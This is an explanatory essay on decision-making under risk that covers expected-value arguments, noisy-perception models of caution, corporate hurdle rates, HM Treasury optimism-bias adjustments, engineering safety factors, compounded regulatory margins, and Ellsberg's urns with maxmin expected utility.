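| 10 | $500 | $474 | 0.95 | 17% |
| 100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | 0.30 | 0.04% |

In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman (2019) recommend that people and firms choose the option with the highest expected value whenever they could afford the worst outcome. They reason that anyone who makes thousands of modest choices over a lifetime is in the same position as someone offered a series of 100 bets. They put the chance of losing money on the 100 bets at 1 in 700, but the exact figure is about 1 in 2,300, which makes their argument slightly stronger.

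Few people see without help how unlikely they are to lose money over a long series of favourable gambles. Rabin and Bazerman describe an experiment in which Benartzi and Thaler offered students a series of 150 such gambles, with an average total gain of $6 and a 1 in 300 chance of losing money overall. Only 49% accepted, and the students' average estimate of the chance of a loss was 1 in 4. When the researchers showed students a picture of the possible totals, 90% accepted. This suggests that most of those who refused had misjudged the odds rather than disliked the risk.

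Judging choices one at a time can also lose money without reducing risk. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices together. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular answers give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose both unpopular answers, which together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are $10 better whatever happens.

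The case for ignoring modest risks depends on the outcomes being close to independent, as Rabin and Bazerman note. If any two of Samuelson's bets had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation for 100 bets would be about $4,950, or 99% of the expected gain. Relative to the expected gain, 100 such bets would be about as risky as ten independent ones. A firm whose projects all depend on the same economy or the same oil price therefore gets much less protection from having many of them.

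The argument also assumes the odds are known. If the colleague believes he has a 50% chance of winning each toss but the true chance is 30%, he loses an average of $10 per bet. He has a 30% chance of coming out ahead on one bet, but only about 22% on 100. Repetition reduces the effect of luck, but not an error that every forecast shares. A firm that follows Rabin and Bazerman's advice therefore needs accurate forecasts more than a timid firm does, because it will act on more of them.

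### Caution as a correction for noisy judgment

Some economists have proposed that cautious behaviour can correct for error. Steiner and Stewart (2016), in *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, apply the winner's curse to a single person's decisions. Her impressions of her options contain random error, so she tends to overvalue the one she picks.

Suppose someone is choosing between $100 in cash and a gamble that is also worth $100, and her estimate of the gamble's value has a standard error of $20. She takes the gamble only when her estimate is above $100. When she takes it, her estimate averages about $116, so she overvalues the gamble by about $16 on average.

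Steiner and Stewart asked which way of perceiving options leads to the best choices when some noise is unavoidable. They found that the best perception is biased, giving too much weight to unlikely events and too little to likely ones. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and usually regard it as a mistake. In an earlier version, *Perceiving Prospects Properly* (2014), they also derived a bias towards the status quo.

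Someone who overweights small chances will buy too much insurance against disaster but also too many lottery tickets, so this bias doesn't make people cautious in general. The result is also about what would be best in a model, so it doesn't show that people acquired these biases because they correct for noise, or that the biases are the right size for the decisions people face now.

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, explain caution more directly. In their model, a person wants the highest expected payoff but perceives amounts of money imprecisely, with errors proportional to the amounts. She therefore unconsciously moves each impression towards the amounts she usually encounters, as the shrinkage formula does. Because the errors are proportional, this shrinks the ratio between two amounts. A true ratio of R seems on average to be R^β,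 where β is the share of an impression's distance from the average (on a logarithmic scale) that she retains.

With a β of 0.8, a prize twice as large as a sure payment seems only 1.74 times as large. The ticket that pays $200 on a coin toss seems worth less than $100 in cash, and she would be indifferent only if the prize were about $238. An observer would think her risk-averse, and equally so if the amounts were $2 and $1. The usual explanation of risk aversion, that extra money matters less to people as they get richer, can't explain the caution over $1 and $2, because winning or losing a dollar hardly changes anyone's wealth.

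Within the model, this caution is a correction, since she would make worse choices if she ignored the noise. But it relies on her assuming that prizes and sure payments come from the same range of amounts. If prizes are usually larger, she shrinks her estimates of them too far and turns down gambles she should take.

Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Perception*, show that similar behaviour can come from an averaging mistake. Their decision maker is also indifferent to risk, and judges a gamble by collecting many noisy impressions of what it might pay. Suppose a gamble pays $25 or $225 with equal probability, and her impressions are proportional to the square roots of these amounts, 5 and 15. If she averages the impressions before converting them to dollars, she gets 10, which corresponds to $100, although the gamble is worth $125. Collecting more impressions doesn't correct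 the error, which disappears only if she keeps the two outcomes separate and converts each impression back into dollars before averaging.

In the main example, a traveller considers buying baggage insurance. She distinguishes between damage and no damage but treats all degrees of damage as one event. An advertisement that emphasizes the total loss of a suitcase makes her think of that outcome too often, so she overestimates the average damage and will pay too much for the policy. Her caution does not correct any error, and it mainly benefits the insurer.

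Netzer and colleagues predict that such people will become less cautious as they gain experience and learn to distinguish the outcomes, and more cautious under time pressure. Khaw, Li and Woodford's model also implies less caution when perception is more precise, so we can't easily use such evidence to tell whether a person's caution is a useful correction or a mistake. A more informative test would be whether cautious people earn more, over many decisions, than they would have by trusting their first impressions.

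### When optimism offsets caution

Gossner and Steiner studied a person who can't retain all the information she encounters before she has to decide. Under certain conditions, the perception strategy that leads her to the best decisions makes her optimistic and overconfident rather than cautious, and gives her an illusion of control.

Gervais and colleagues describe a case in which managers' overconfidence benefits a firm's owners. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a manager has only one employer and suffers more if it does badly. A manager who judges a project accurately therefore tends to be more cautious than shareholders would like, and often waits for more information while a competitor takes the opportunity.

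Suppose, in their model, that a firm has $500,000 and can spend it all on a project that will return either $1 million or nothing. After a favourable report, the chance of success is 75%. The manager can invest now, which is worth $750,000 on average, or wait until the outcome is certain. If the project is still available then, the firm will invest only if the project is going to succeed, so it will have $875,000 on average. If the project is no longer available, the firm keeps its $500,000. Investing now is better for shareholders unless the project has more than a two-thirds chance of remaining available.

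Suppose also that the manager's satisfaction rises with the square root of the firm's value, a common way to represent risk aversion. What she does then depends on how much she trusts the report:

| Chance of success she believes | She invests now if the chance of the project remaining available is below |
|---|---|
| 75% (correct) | 20% |
| 88% | 67% |
| 95% | 87% |

A manager who believes the chance of success is 88% makes exactly the choices shareholders want, but one who believes it is 95% will sometimes invest too early. For example, if the project is 80% likely to remain available, waiting is worth $800,000 on average, so investing now costs shareholders $50,000.

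The moderately overconfident manager makes better decisions but worse forecasts, since she expects 88% of such projects to succeed when only 75% do. Anyone who budgets on her forecasts will be disappointed more often than someone who uses a realistic but timid manager's forecasts.

Gervais and colleagues conclude that moderate overconfidence or optimism can raise a firm's value, but extreme forms destroy it. Optimistic managers will also sometimes accept projects that lose money on average. Firms have trouble keeping these traits moderate because they tend to promote managers who have succeeded, and successful people tend to take too much credit and become more overconfident. Gervais and colleagues suggest that firms can restrain such managers by demanding a higher return from risky projects.

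### High hurdle rates

A firm usually compares projects by their present value, which is the sum today that would grow into the future payoff if it earned a given annual return. The standard advice is to set that return at the cost of capital, the return that investors and lenders require. Firms often use a higher figure, called a hurdle rate, and a manager may regard the difference as an allowance for optimistic forecasts.

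For *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting* (2011), Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan sent questionnaires to the chief financial officers of 4,600 American companies in October 2003. Of these companies, 127 responded, and the researchers could match 93 with financial data. The average hurdle rate was 14.8%, about twice the cost of capital they calculated for the firms. An earlier survey by Poterba and Summers found an average of 12.2% after adjusting for inflation, or about 17.8% before. With fewer than 3% of the companies responding, the exact averages are uncertain, but both surveys found high hurdle rates.

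In *Corporate Investment Decision Practices And the Hurdle Rate Premium Puzzle*, Meier and Tarhan reported on the same 127 companies and called the gap a puzzle. They and Jagannathan later proposed an explanation that doesn't involve optimism. A firm with too few managers or staff to carry out every profitable project may do better to decline a modest one now and keep its people free for a better one later. The evidence fits this fairly well. Measures of how much a firm could gain by waiting explained 35% of the variation in hurdle rates, while the standard model of the cost of equity explained only 10%. Fast-growing firms and firms with plenty of cash used higher rates, which a shortage of money doesn't easily explain.

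Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* They also found that firms appeared to raise their rates for firm-specific risks, which shareholders can largely avoid by owning shares in many companies. This looks more like the excessive caution that Kahneman and Lovallo described than a correction for bad forecasts. *Sticky Discount Rates* lists other possible motives for keeping a rate fixed: disciplining divisions, preventing managers from building empires, and avoiding the difficulty of estimating the cost of capital.

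None of this rules out optimism as a further reason. Fast-growing firms may also make the most optimistic forecasts, and these surveys did not compare each firm's forecasts with its results. If hurdle rates correct for optimism, firms whose past forecasts were more inflated should have higher rates.

Even as a deliberate correction, a high hurdle rate suits only some errors. Suppose a firm's cost of capital is 10%, its forecasts of income are 20% too high, and it uses a rate of 15% to compensate. The correct adjustment is to multiply every forecast by 1/1.2, or 0.833. Using the higher rate instead multiplies the present value of income n years away by (1.10/1.15)ⁿ:

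| Years until the income arrives | Adjustment needed | Adjustment made | Resulting error in present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.957 | 15% too high |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.837 | Less than 1% too high |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.641 | 23% too low |
| 30 | 0.833 | 0.264 | 68% too low |

The two adjustments match only at about four years. A firm using this method will still overvalue projects that pay off sooner and will reject good projects that pay off much later. The higher rate also doesn't correct underestimated construction costs due at the start. It shrinks large costs at the end of a project, such as dismantling a plant, which makes the project look better.

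A higher discount rate exactly corrects one kind of optimism, which is ignoring a constant annual risk that the project will fail completely and stop producing income. The overestimate then grows with time in the same way as the adjustment. Raising the rate from 10% to 15% corrects for overlooking a risk of about 4.3% a year.

Hurdle rates can also encourage the inflated forecasts they are supposed to correct. If a manager knows that head office discounts at 15% instead of 10%, she can restore the value of income expected in ten years by inflating her forecast of it by 56%. If head office notices and raises the rate again, she can inflate further. Managers who forecast honestly will lose funding to those who don't, and the firm will learn less and less from its forecasts. A critic objected in a published comment that Lovallo and Kahneman's *Delusions of Success* underrated this deliberate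 "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started.

Excessive hurdle rates may also harm the wider economy. Gormsen and Huber (2023), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, find that the gap between the rates firms use and their cost of capital has grown since 2000, and that this growth accounts for a shortfall in American investment.

### Correcting the forecast instead

Kahneman and Lovallo's diagnosis suggests a more direct remedy, the "outside view", which looks at how similar projects turned out. In reference-class forecasting, which applies this view, the analyst chooses a group of comparable completed projects, works out how far their results differed from their forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. Because the method uses actual results, it can remove a bias that all the forecasts share, which shrinkage alone can't do. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, planners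 first used it in practice on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh.

Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, used past projects to calculate how much British planners should add to their cost estimates. For a railway, the figures were 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. On an estimate of £100 million, a planner would add £40 million to correct for the typical overrun, and another £17 million as extra caution if they particularly wanted to avoid exceeding the budget. A high hurdle rate combines correction and caution in one number, so nobody can tell how much of it is correction.

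Until 2003, the British Treasury also included an allowance for optimism in its discount rate, telling departments to discount future costs and benefits at 6% a year after inflation. The 2003 edition of *The Green Book*, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, "unbundled" the rate by lowering it to 3.5% and introducing a separate adjustment for optimism. The change mattered most for long-lived projects. *Flood and Coastal Defence Project Appraisal Guidance* shows that the new rates, which fall further for distant years, raised the present value of a steady annual benefit by 47% over 50 years and by 70% over 100.

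The adjustment for optimism remains separate from the adjustment for risk in the discount rate. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) requires analysts to raise their estimates of costs and durations and reduce their estimates of benefits at the start of an appraisal. They should base these changes on the average errors in past forecasts for similar projects, made by their own organisation or similar ones. The standard discount rate is still 3.5% for the first 30 years. Freeman and Groom's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* recommends lowering it to 3%, with 2% as the risk-free rate and 1% for systematic risk, which combining many projects doesn't remove.

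Departments without suitable records can use the standard percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*. These date from a 2002 study of large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald, and the Treasury's 2026 examples still use them:

| Type of project | Added to capital cost: starting figure | Added to capital cost: target after managing risks | Added to construction time: starting figure |
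|---|---|---|---|
| Standard building | 24% | 2% | 4% |
| Non-standard building | 51% | 4% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% | 25% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% | 54% |

The starting figures are the average overruns that Mott MacDonald found for projects at the outline stage of planning, and applying them can change which option looks best. Suppose a standard office and an innovative one would each cost £100 million, with benefits of £150 million and £160 million respectively. The adjustments raise the costs to £124 million and £151 million, so the net benefit falls from £50 million to £26 million for the standard office and from £60 million to £9 million for the innovative one. The innovative office now ranks lower because past forecasts for such buildings were more biased, not because of uncertainty itself.

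Planners can reduce the addition as they deal with particular risks. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes an unusual engineering project estimated to cost £100 million, to which the analysts first add £66 million. They then identify a problem that would add £30 million to the cost. Spending £10 million to prevent it raises the basic cost to £110 million but reduces the addition to £36 million, so the total falls from £166 million to £146 million.

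The example deducts the full £30 million without giving the problem's probability. If the problem had only a 50% chance of occurring, it would account for about £15 million of the expected overrun, and deducting £30 million would make the estimate too optimistic again. Planners who want approval also have a reason to exaggerate how well they have managed their risks. The Treasury requires clear evidence, which should be independently verified, before planners reduce the addition.

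The standard percentages also have gaps, because Mott MacDonald didn't have enough data to recommend figures for overestimated benefits, or for operating costs except in outsourcing projects. When analysts have no other evidence, the Treasury advises them to calculate how far benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile, and to judge how likely such a fall is. A project's estimated benefits may therefore still be too high even if its costs have been corrected well.

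Records of completed projects also leave out those that departments rejected. If selection explains part of the overruns, as Eliasson and Fosgerau argued, the standard additions already correct for some of the optimizer's curse. In that case, they are about right for budgeting a project a department has already chosen, but too large on average for the candidates it is still comparing.

*Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* lists strategic misrepresentation and economic incentives, alongside optimism, as possible causes of underestimated costs. A fixed percentage doesn't remove those incentives. A planner who knows that the Treasury will add 44% to her estimate can cancel the addition by submitting a figure about 31% too low. But the department can compare her estimate directly with the final cost, which it can't do with a hurdle rate, and adjust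 the percentage for its next project.

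## What do engineering safety margins compensate for?

The Treasury can base its additions on the errors in past forecasts. Engineers have less evidence of this kind, because the structures they design rarely fail, and they have long relied on a simpler form of caution, the safety factor. This is the load a structure should be able to withstand divided by the greatest load its designers expect it to carry. A hook that should hold 20 tonnes and is expected to lift at most 10 has a safety factor of 2.

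The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code for boilers and pressure vessels. It limits the stress in a vessel's wall to a fraction of the steel's tensile strength, which is the stress at which the steel breaks. In a comparison of the code's editions, Oak Ridge National Laboratory reproduces a history of this fraction:

| Period | Safety factor on tensile strength | Stress allowed in steel that breaks at 70,000 psi |
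|---|---|---|
| Before the Second World War | 5 | 14,000 psi |
| From the war until the late 1990s | 4 | 17,500 psi |
| From 1998 | 3.5 | 20,000 psi |

The wall thickness a vessel needs at a given pressure is roughly inversely proportional to the allowed stress, so lowering the safety factor from 5 to 3.5 cuts the steel by up to 30%. The saving is smaller where the code's separate limit on permanent stretching is stricter.

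The committee lowered the factor from 5 to 4 to save steel during the war, although nobody had shown that 5 was too high. The later reduction had more support, including better methods of analysis and inspection, compulsory quality control from 1973, and a long record of safe operation. Manufacturers also wanted it because foreign competitors could use thinner walls. A good safety record shows that a margin is large enough, but not whether a smaller one would also have been enough.

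The most dangerous equipment doesn't always have the largest safety factor. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give ASME factors of 3 for nuclear components and 5 for heating boilers. The code requires much less quality assurance for the boilers, so their larger margin compensates for the reduced checking.

### What the margin has to absorb

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five sources of failure that safety factors are supposed to cover:

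1. loads higher than the designers foresaw
2. materials worse than they foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure might fail
4. ways of failing that nobody knows about
5. human error, for example in the design

Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary, at least within the ordinary range, but they can't measure errors in their own theories or unforeseen causes of failure in the same way.

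Not all engineers accept the whole list. American rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times its limit load, the greatest load expected in service. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen draw on their NASA careers to argue that many engineers misunderstand this factor. They say it is there to cover loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts slightly thinner than the analysis assumed, but not faulty analysis, weak material, poor design or manufacturing mistakes. The strength figures for aerospace alloys, for instance, already include a statistical allowance for variation.

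All these problems use up the same margin. Suppose an aircraft with a safety factor of 1.5 meets a load 20% above the limit, and its material is 10% weaker than the designers assumed. The remaining factor is 1.5 × 0.9 / 1.2, or about 1.13, and the structure holds. If the stresses are also 15% higher than the analysis predicted, the remaining factor is about 0.98 and the structure fails. An engineer who relies on the factor to excuse a rough analysis therefore leaves less margin for excess loads and weak material.

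Aircraft sometimes need that protection. In 1979 a Boeing 727 fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and landed badly damaged, but all 89 people on board survived. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in turbulence far beyond its design limit. But extra strength adds weight, and Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the safety factor to 1.25 would reduce an aircraft's structural weight by 10.5%.

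### Safety factors or failure probabilities?

According to *The Structural Engineer*'s introduction to *A history of the safety factors* (2011), engineers calculate stresses to a precision of 0.01% and then add a margin of 50% to 100%. The main alternative to such margins is probabilistic design, in which engineers estimate the chance of failure and strengthen the structure until that chance is acceptably low.

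The case for this is that a safety factor alone says little about safety. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that strength and load both vary, so the ratio between them varies too, and a single value describes only the middle of its distribution. The table assumes that the ratio has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed:

| Median ratio of strength to load | Spread (standard deviation of the logarithm) | Chance of failure |
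|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 in 24 |

The structure with the smallest safety factor is the safest. Real calculations show similar gaps between safety factors and failure probabilities. *AI-assisted reliability-based design framework for tunnel concrete linings in weak rocks* reports a failure probability above 38% with a safety factor of 1.11. In *Probabilistic Design of Sea Defences*, Bakker and Vrijling found that the Dutch guidelines for dikes and dunes were inconsistent with probabilistic principles. Failure probabilities in their illustrative calculations differed by a factor of 1,000.

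Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, accept part of this case. They consider probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps. But they argue that most applications involve too much uncertainty for the analysis to give an objective probability of failure, and that safety factors remain indispensable for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

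Failures come from extreme loads, about which there is little data. Suppose engineers know that a load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 30, but can't tell whether it follows a lognormal or a gamma distribution, which have similar shapes. Under either one, the load will exceed 150 about 6% of the time. But the chance that it will exceed 300 is 1 in 20,000 under the lognormal and 1 in 400,000 under the gamma, a difference of a factor of 20.

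The calculation itself may also be wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated risk of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install them anyway. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the ship has a 1 in 100 chance of sinking. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possible mistake.

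This example also suggests a reply to Hansson, because the calculation included the possibility of a mistake as a probability like any other. At 11 in a million, the lifeboats would still cost about $90 million per life, so an engineer who installs them must either suspect a larger error or value lives very highly. Vrouwenvelder (2014) notes in *Reliability based structural design* that a Bayesian analysis should in principle cover every uncertainty, yet engineers still rely on separate concepts such as robustness and quality assurance. The probability of an unnoticed mistake is usually little more than a guess, so a fixed margin may allow for it as well as a calculation would, and more simply.

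Many building codes combine the two approaches through partial safety factors. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, explain that the designer typically starts with a high load, such as the 95th percentile, and a low strength, such as the 5th percentile. She then multiplies the load by one factor and divides the strength by another. The percentiles reflect measured variation, and the factors can allow for errors in the model and for how many people a collapse would endanger. *Shallow foundation design* reports that, for foundations, the European Union and the United Kingdom use partial factors, North America, Japan and the Netherlands use reliability-based design, and a single overall factor is more common elsewhere.

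### When errors cost more in one direction

Even if every estimate were unbiased, it would make sense to build too strong more often than too weak, because a collapse is far worse than some unused steel. Allowing for how many people a collapse would endanger is therefore separate from correcting an estimate.

Suppose a town is choosing the capacity of a pumping station. Each unit of capacity that falls short of the peak inflow costs c_under in flood damage, and each unit of unused capacity costs c_over. Let F(q) be the probability that the inflow is no greater than q. Adding one small unit to a capacity of q saves c_under if the inflow turns out to be greater than q, and wastes c_over otherwise. The extra unit is therefore worth adding as long as

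c_under × (1 − F(q)) > c_over × F(q)

The best capacity is the one at which the two sides are equal, which gives

F(q) = c_under / (c_under + c_over)

If a shortfall costs 99 times as much per unit as an excess, the right-hand side is 0.99, so the town should build for the 99th percentile of inflow. For a normally distributed inflow with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10:

| Cost of a shortfall relative to an excess | Best percentile | Best capacity |
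|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 100 |
| 9 | 90th | 113 |
| 99 | 99th | 123 |

The town that builds for 123 units still expects an inflow of 100. If past forecasts were 10 units too low on average, it should first correct the forecast to 110, then add the same 23-unit margin and build for 133. More accurate forecasts would reduce both the correction and the margin, but removing only the bias would leave the margin at 23.

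The percentile formula applies only when costs rise in proportion to the error, but a bridge that is slightly too weak collapses as completely as one that is far too weak. The designer should keep adding strength until the cost of one more unit equals the cost of a collapse multiplied by the resulting drop in its probability. With the same distribution, and a collapse that costs 10,000 times as much as a unit of strength, the best design value is about 135.

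After the North Sea flood of 1953, the Dutch Delta Commission compared the cost of stronger dikes with the losses from a flood, including deaths, according to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. It found that the annual chance of flooding all of central Holland should be below about 1 in 125,000, but it recommended a standard of 1 in 10,000, citing the large uncertainties in the analysis.

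### Stacked caution

A cautious design value causes problems when someone else mistakes it for a forecast. If the pumping station's builders take 123 as the expected inflow and add another 23%, they will build for about 152, more than five standard deviations above the average.

Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that American regulators were compounding safety margins when they estimated cancer risks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated how much of a substance factories released, how much of it people took in, and how likely that dose was to cause cancer, and its analysts tended to choose a high figure at each step. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and for the highest individual risk they assumed that someone spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They used results from the most sensitive strain of animal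 and counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and analysts set each at twice its expected value, their estimate is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk.

Setting every factor at a high percentile also puts their product at a much higher one. Suppose the five factors are independent and lognormal with equal spread, and each is set at its 95th percentile. Each factor's logarithm is then 1.645 standard deviations above its average, so the logarithm of the product, which is the sum of the five, is 5 × 1.645 of those standard deviations above its average. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √5 times as large as that of each logarithm, as with repeated bets. The logarithm of the product is therefore 1.645 × √5, or 3.68, of its own standard deviations above average, which puts the product at about its 99.99th percentile.

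The next table assumes that each factor's 95th percentile is twice its median:

| Number of factors | Estimate with every factor at its 95th percentile (multiple of the median) | Chance that the true value is higher | True 95th percentile of the product (multiple of the median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 in 100 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 in 460 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 8,500 | 4.7 |
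| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 10 million | 9.0 |

A regulator who wants the 95th percentile of a product of five factors should set each factor at only about its 77th percentile, because the margins compound. They compound less if the factors tend to be high or low together, and not at all if the factors always rise and fall together.

Toxicologists multiply cautious factors as well. Hansson's *Safety Factors* traces the practice to 1954, when two scientists at the Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing the dose that caused no harm in animals by 100. Toxicologists now usually explain this figure as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people, and another 10 for differences among people. They may add further factors for short studies or missing data. If 50 milligrams per kilogram a day does no harm in a short study on mice, these two factors and a further 5 for the short study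 reduce the acceptable dose to 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day.

### How uneven margins distort comparisons

If every risk estimate were 32 times too high, regulators would spend too much on safety overall but could still address the worst hazards first. But the exaggeration varies, and it tends to be greatest where knowledge is poorest. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B. If analysts overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10, B will appear 2.5 times as dangerous as A. A regulator who then bans B may drive people to use A, the more dangerous substance.

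The same can happen when each bound is accurate. In another of their examples, chemical A causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000, so its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of A. The LCB rule, applied to harm, selects the chemical with the lower upper bound on risk, which is A. Risk aversion doesn't justify this choice for an individual, because the only outcomes are getting cancer or not, and B makes cancer less likely.

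The EPA faced a comparison of this kind in 1985, when it tightened the limit on lead in petrol. Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million down to public exposures of a few parts per billion. For lead, it had counted only effects documented near current exposures, and its estimate of heart disease deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The uneven methods didn't change the decision, because even the cautious estimate for benzene emissions from service stations was under four cancers a year, while the lead rule might prevent 5,000 deaths.

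Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use the expected risk. If scientists think there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. Policymakers who consider cancer worse than other causes of death can then give each cancer case more weight when they compare costs and benefits. That way, they add the extra caution only once, where others can see it.

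Regulators were slow to change. In 1991 the Cato Institute published much the same complaint about federal risk assessments, and the Mercatus Center (2012) was still arguing that policy choices hidden in them distorted estimates of what regulations achieve. Both organisations generally favour less regulation.

### The defence of conservative defaults

In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputed the view in Congress that risk experts are overcautious. One reason to doubt that view is that an assessment can be cautious about everything it includes and still leave something out. For example, the EPA's figures for lead omitted women and most men. If five cautious inputs make an estimate 32 times too high, but the analysts missed an effect that makes the true risk ten times greater, the estimate ends up only about three times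 too high.

There are also reasons for individual defaults. Analysts use the most sensitive strain of animal partly because some people are more sensitive than average. The EPA's upper bound for the effect of small doses is more stable than the best-fitting estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that the best-fitting estimate can change greatly with slight changes in the data. They also concede that at several critical steps nobody can objectively judge which model is right, so an expected risk would have to rest on experts' subjective probabilities. A defender of defaults can argue that a fixed rule is harder for an interested party to manipulate than the opinions of an expert panel.

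The percentile formula supports a margin if underestimating a risk causes deaths while overestimating it only costs money. This is the other main defence of margins, but caution can cause deaths too. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong rule of precaution forbids every option, since inaction and strict regulation also create risks. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, find that the FDA gives too much weight to the harm from approving a bad drug compared with the harm from withholding a good one. If the two errors cause equally many deaths, the formula gives the 50th percentile, and this defence no longer justifies a margin.

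## Is it rational to choose by the worst plausible case?

The percentile formula needs a probability for every level of inflow, and Nichols and Zeckhauser's expected risk needs one for every theory about a chemical. When nobody can supply these probabilities, a decision maker may instead compare options by how badly each could plausibly turn out. People disagree about whether a rational person can choose this way, and much of the argument concerns two of Ellsberg's examples.

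### Ellsberg's urns

In the two-urn example, the player knows that the first urn is half red and half black, but not how the second urn's 100 balls are divided. A bet pays $100 if the player names the colour of the ball she draws. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to draw from the first urn. No probabilities fit these choices. A player who prefers to bet on black from the first urn must think that black has less than a 50% chance in the second. She must think the same of red, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

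The other example uses one urn of 90 balls. Thirty are black, and the other 60 are red or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 |
| Red | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 |

People often prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, but prefer a bet on red or yellow to a bet on black or yellow. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an outcome that two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Adding yellow to both bets changes them in the same way, so someone who prefers black to red should also prefer black or yellow to red or yellow. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone who obeys this principle and a few others acts as if she assigned each event a single probability and maximised expected utility, where utility measures how much an outcome is worth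 to her.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) considered the choices deliberate and orderly, and thought many reasonable people would make them. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) survey the later experiments and theories, and describe this kind of ambiguity as ubiquitous in the real world.

### Maximising the minimum

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989, proposed a rule that fits both examples. Someone who knows too little to settle on one probability distribution considers a set of them, C. She works out each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set, and judges the option by the lowest result:

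value of option f = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P

She then picks the option with the highest value. Suppose her utility is proportional to money. If she thinks the second urn could hold anything from 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on either colour is worth $40 to her, compared with $50 for a bet on the first urn. If she thinks any mix is possible, the bet on the second urn is worth nothing to her.

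Most of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms are standard. They require, for example, that a decision-maker can rank any two options, that her rankings are transitive, and that she never ranks one option below another if the first is at least as good whatever happens. Two others make their theory distinctive.

*Uncertainty aversion* means that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Suppose she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red from the second urn. The two bets hedge each other, so her chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains. The mixture is therefore worth $50, although each bet alone is worth $40.

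*Certainty-independence* means that her ranking of two options stays the same if she mixes both, in the same proportions, with the same sure payoff. The standard independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any third option, which leaves no room for hedging. Suppose she can choose between the bet on black and a gamble with a known 45% chance of $100:

| | Known 45% chance | Bet on black, second urn |
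|---|---|---|
| Alone | $45.00 | $40.00 |
| Mixed half and half with a sure $20 | $32.50 | $30.00 |
| Mixed half and half with a bet on red, second urn | $42.50 | $50.00 |

The sure payment does not change the ranking, but the bet on red reverses it, because that bet hedges the bet on black but not the other gamble. The standard axiom forbids this reversal, while certainty-independence allows it.

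Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies their axioms if and only if her choices follow the worst-case rule for some set of probability distributions and some utility function. They also connect the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1950 criterion of minimising the largest expected loss.

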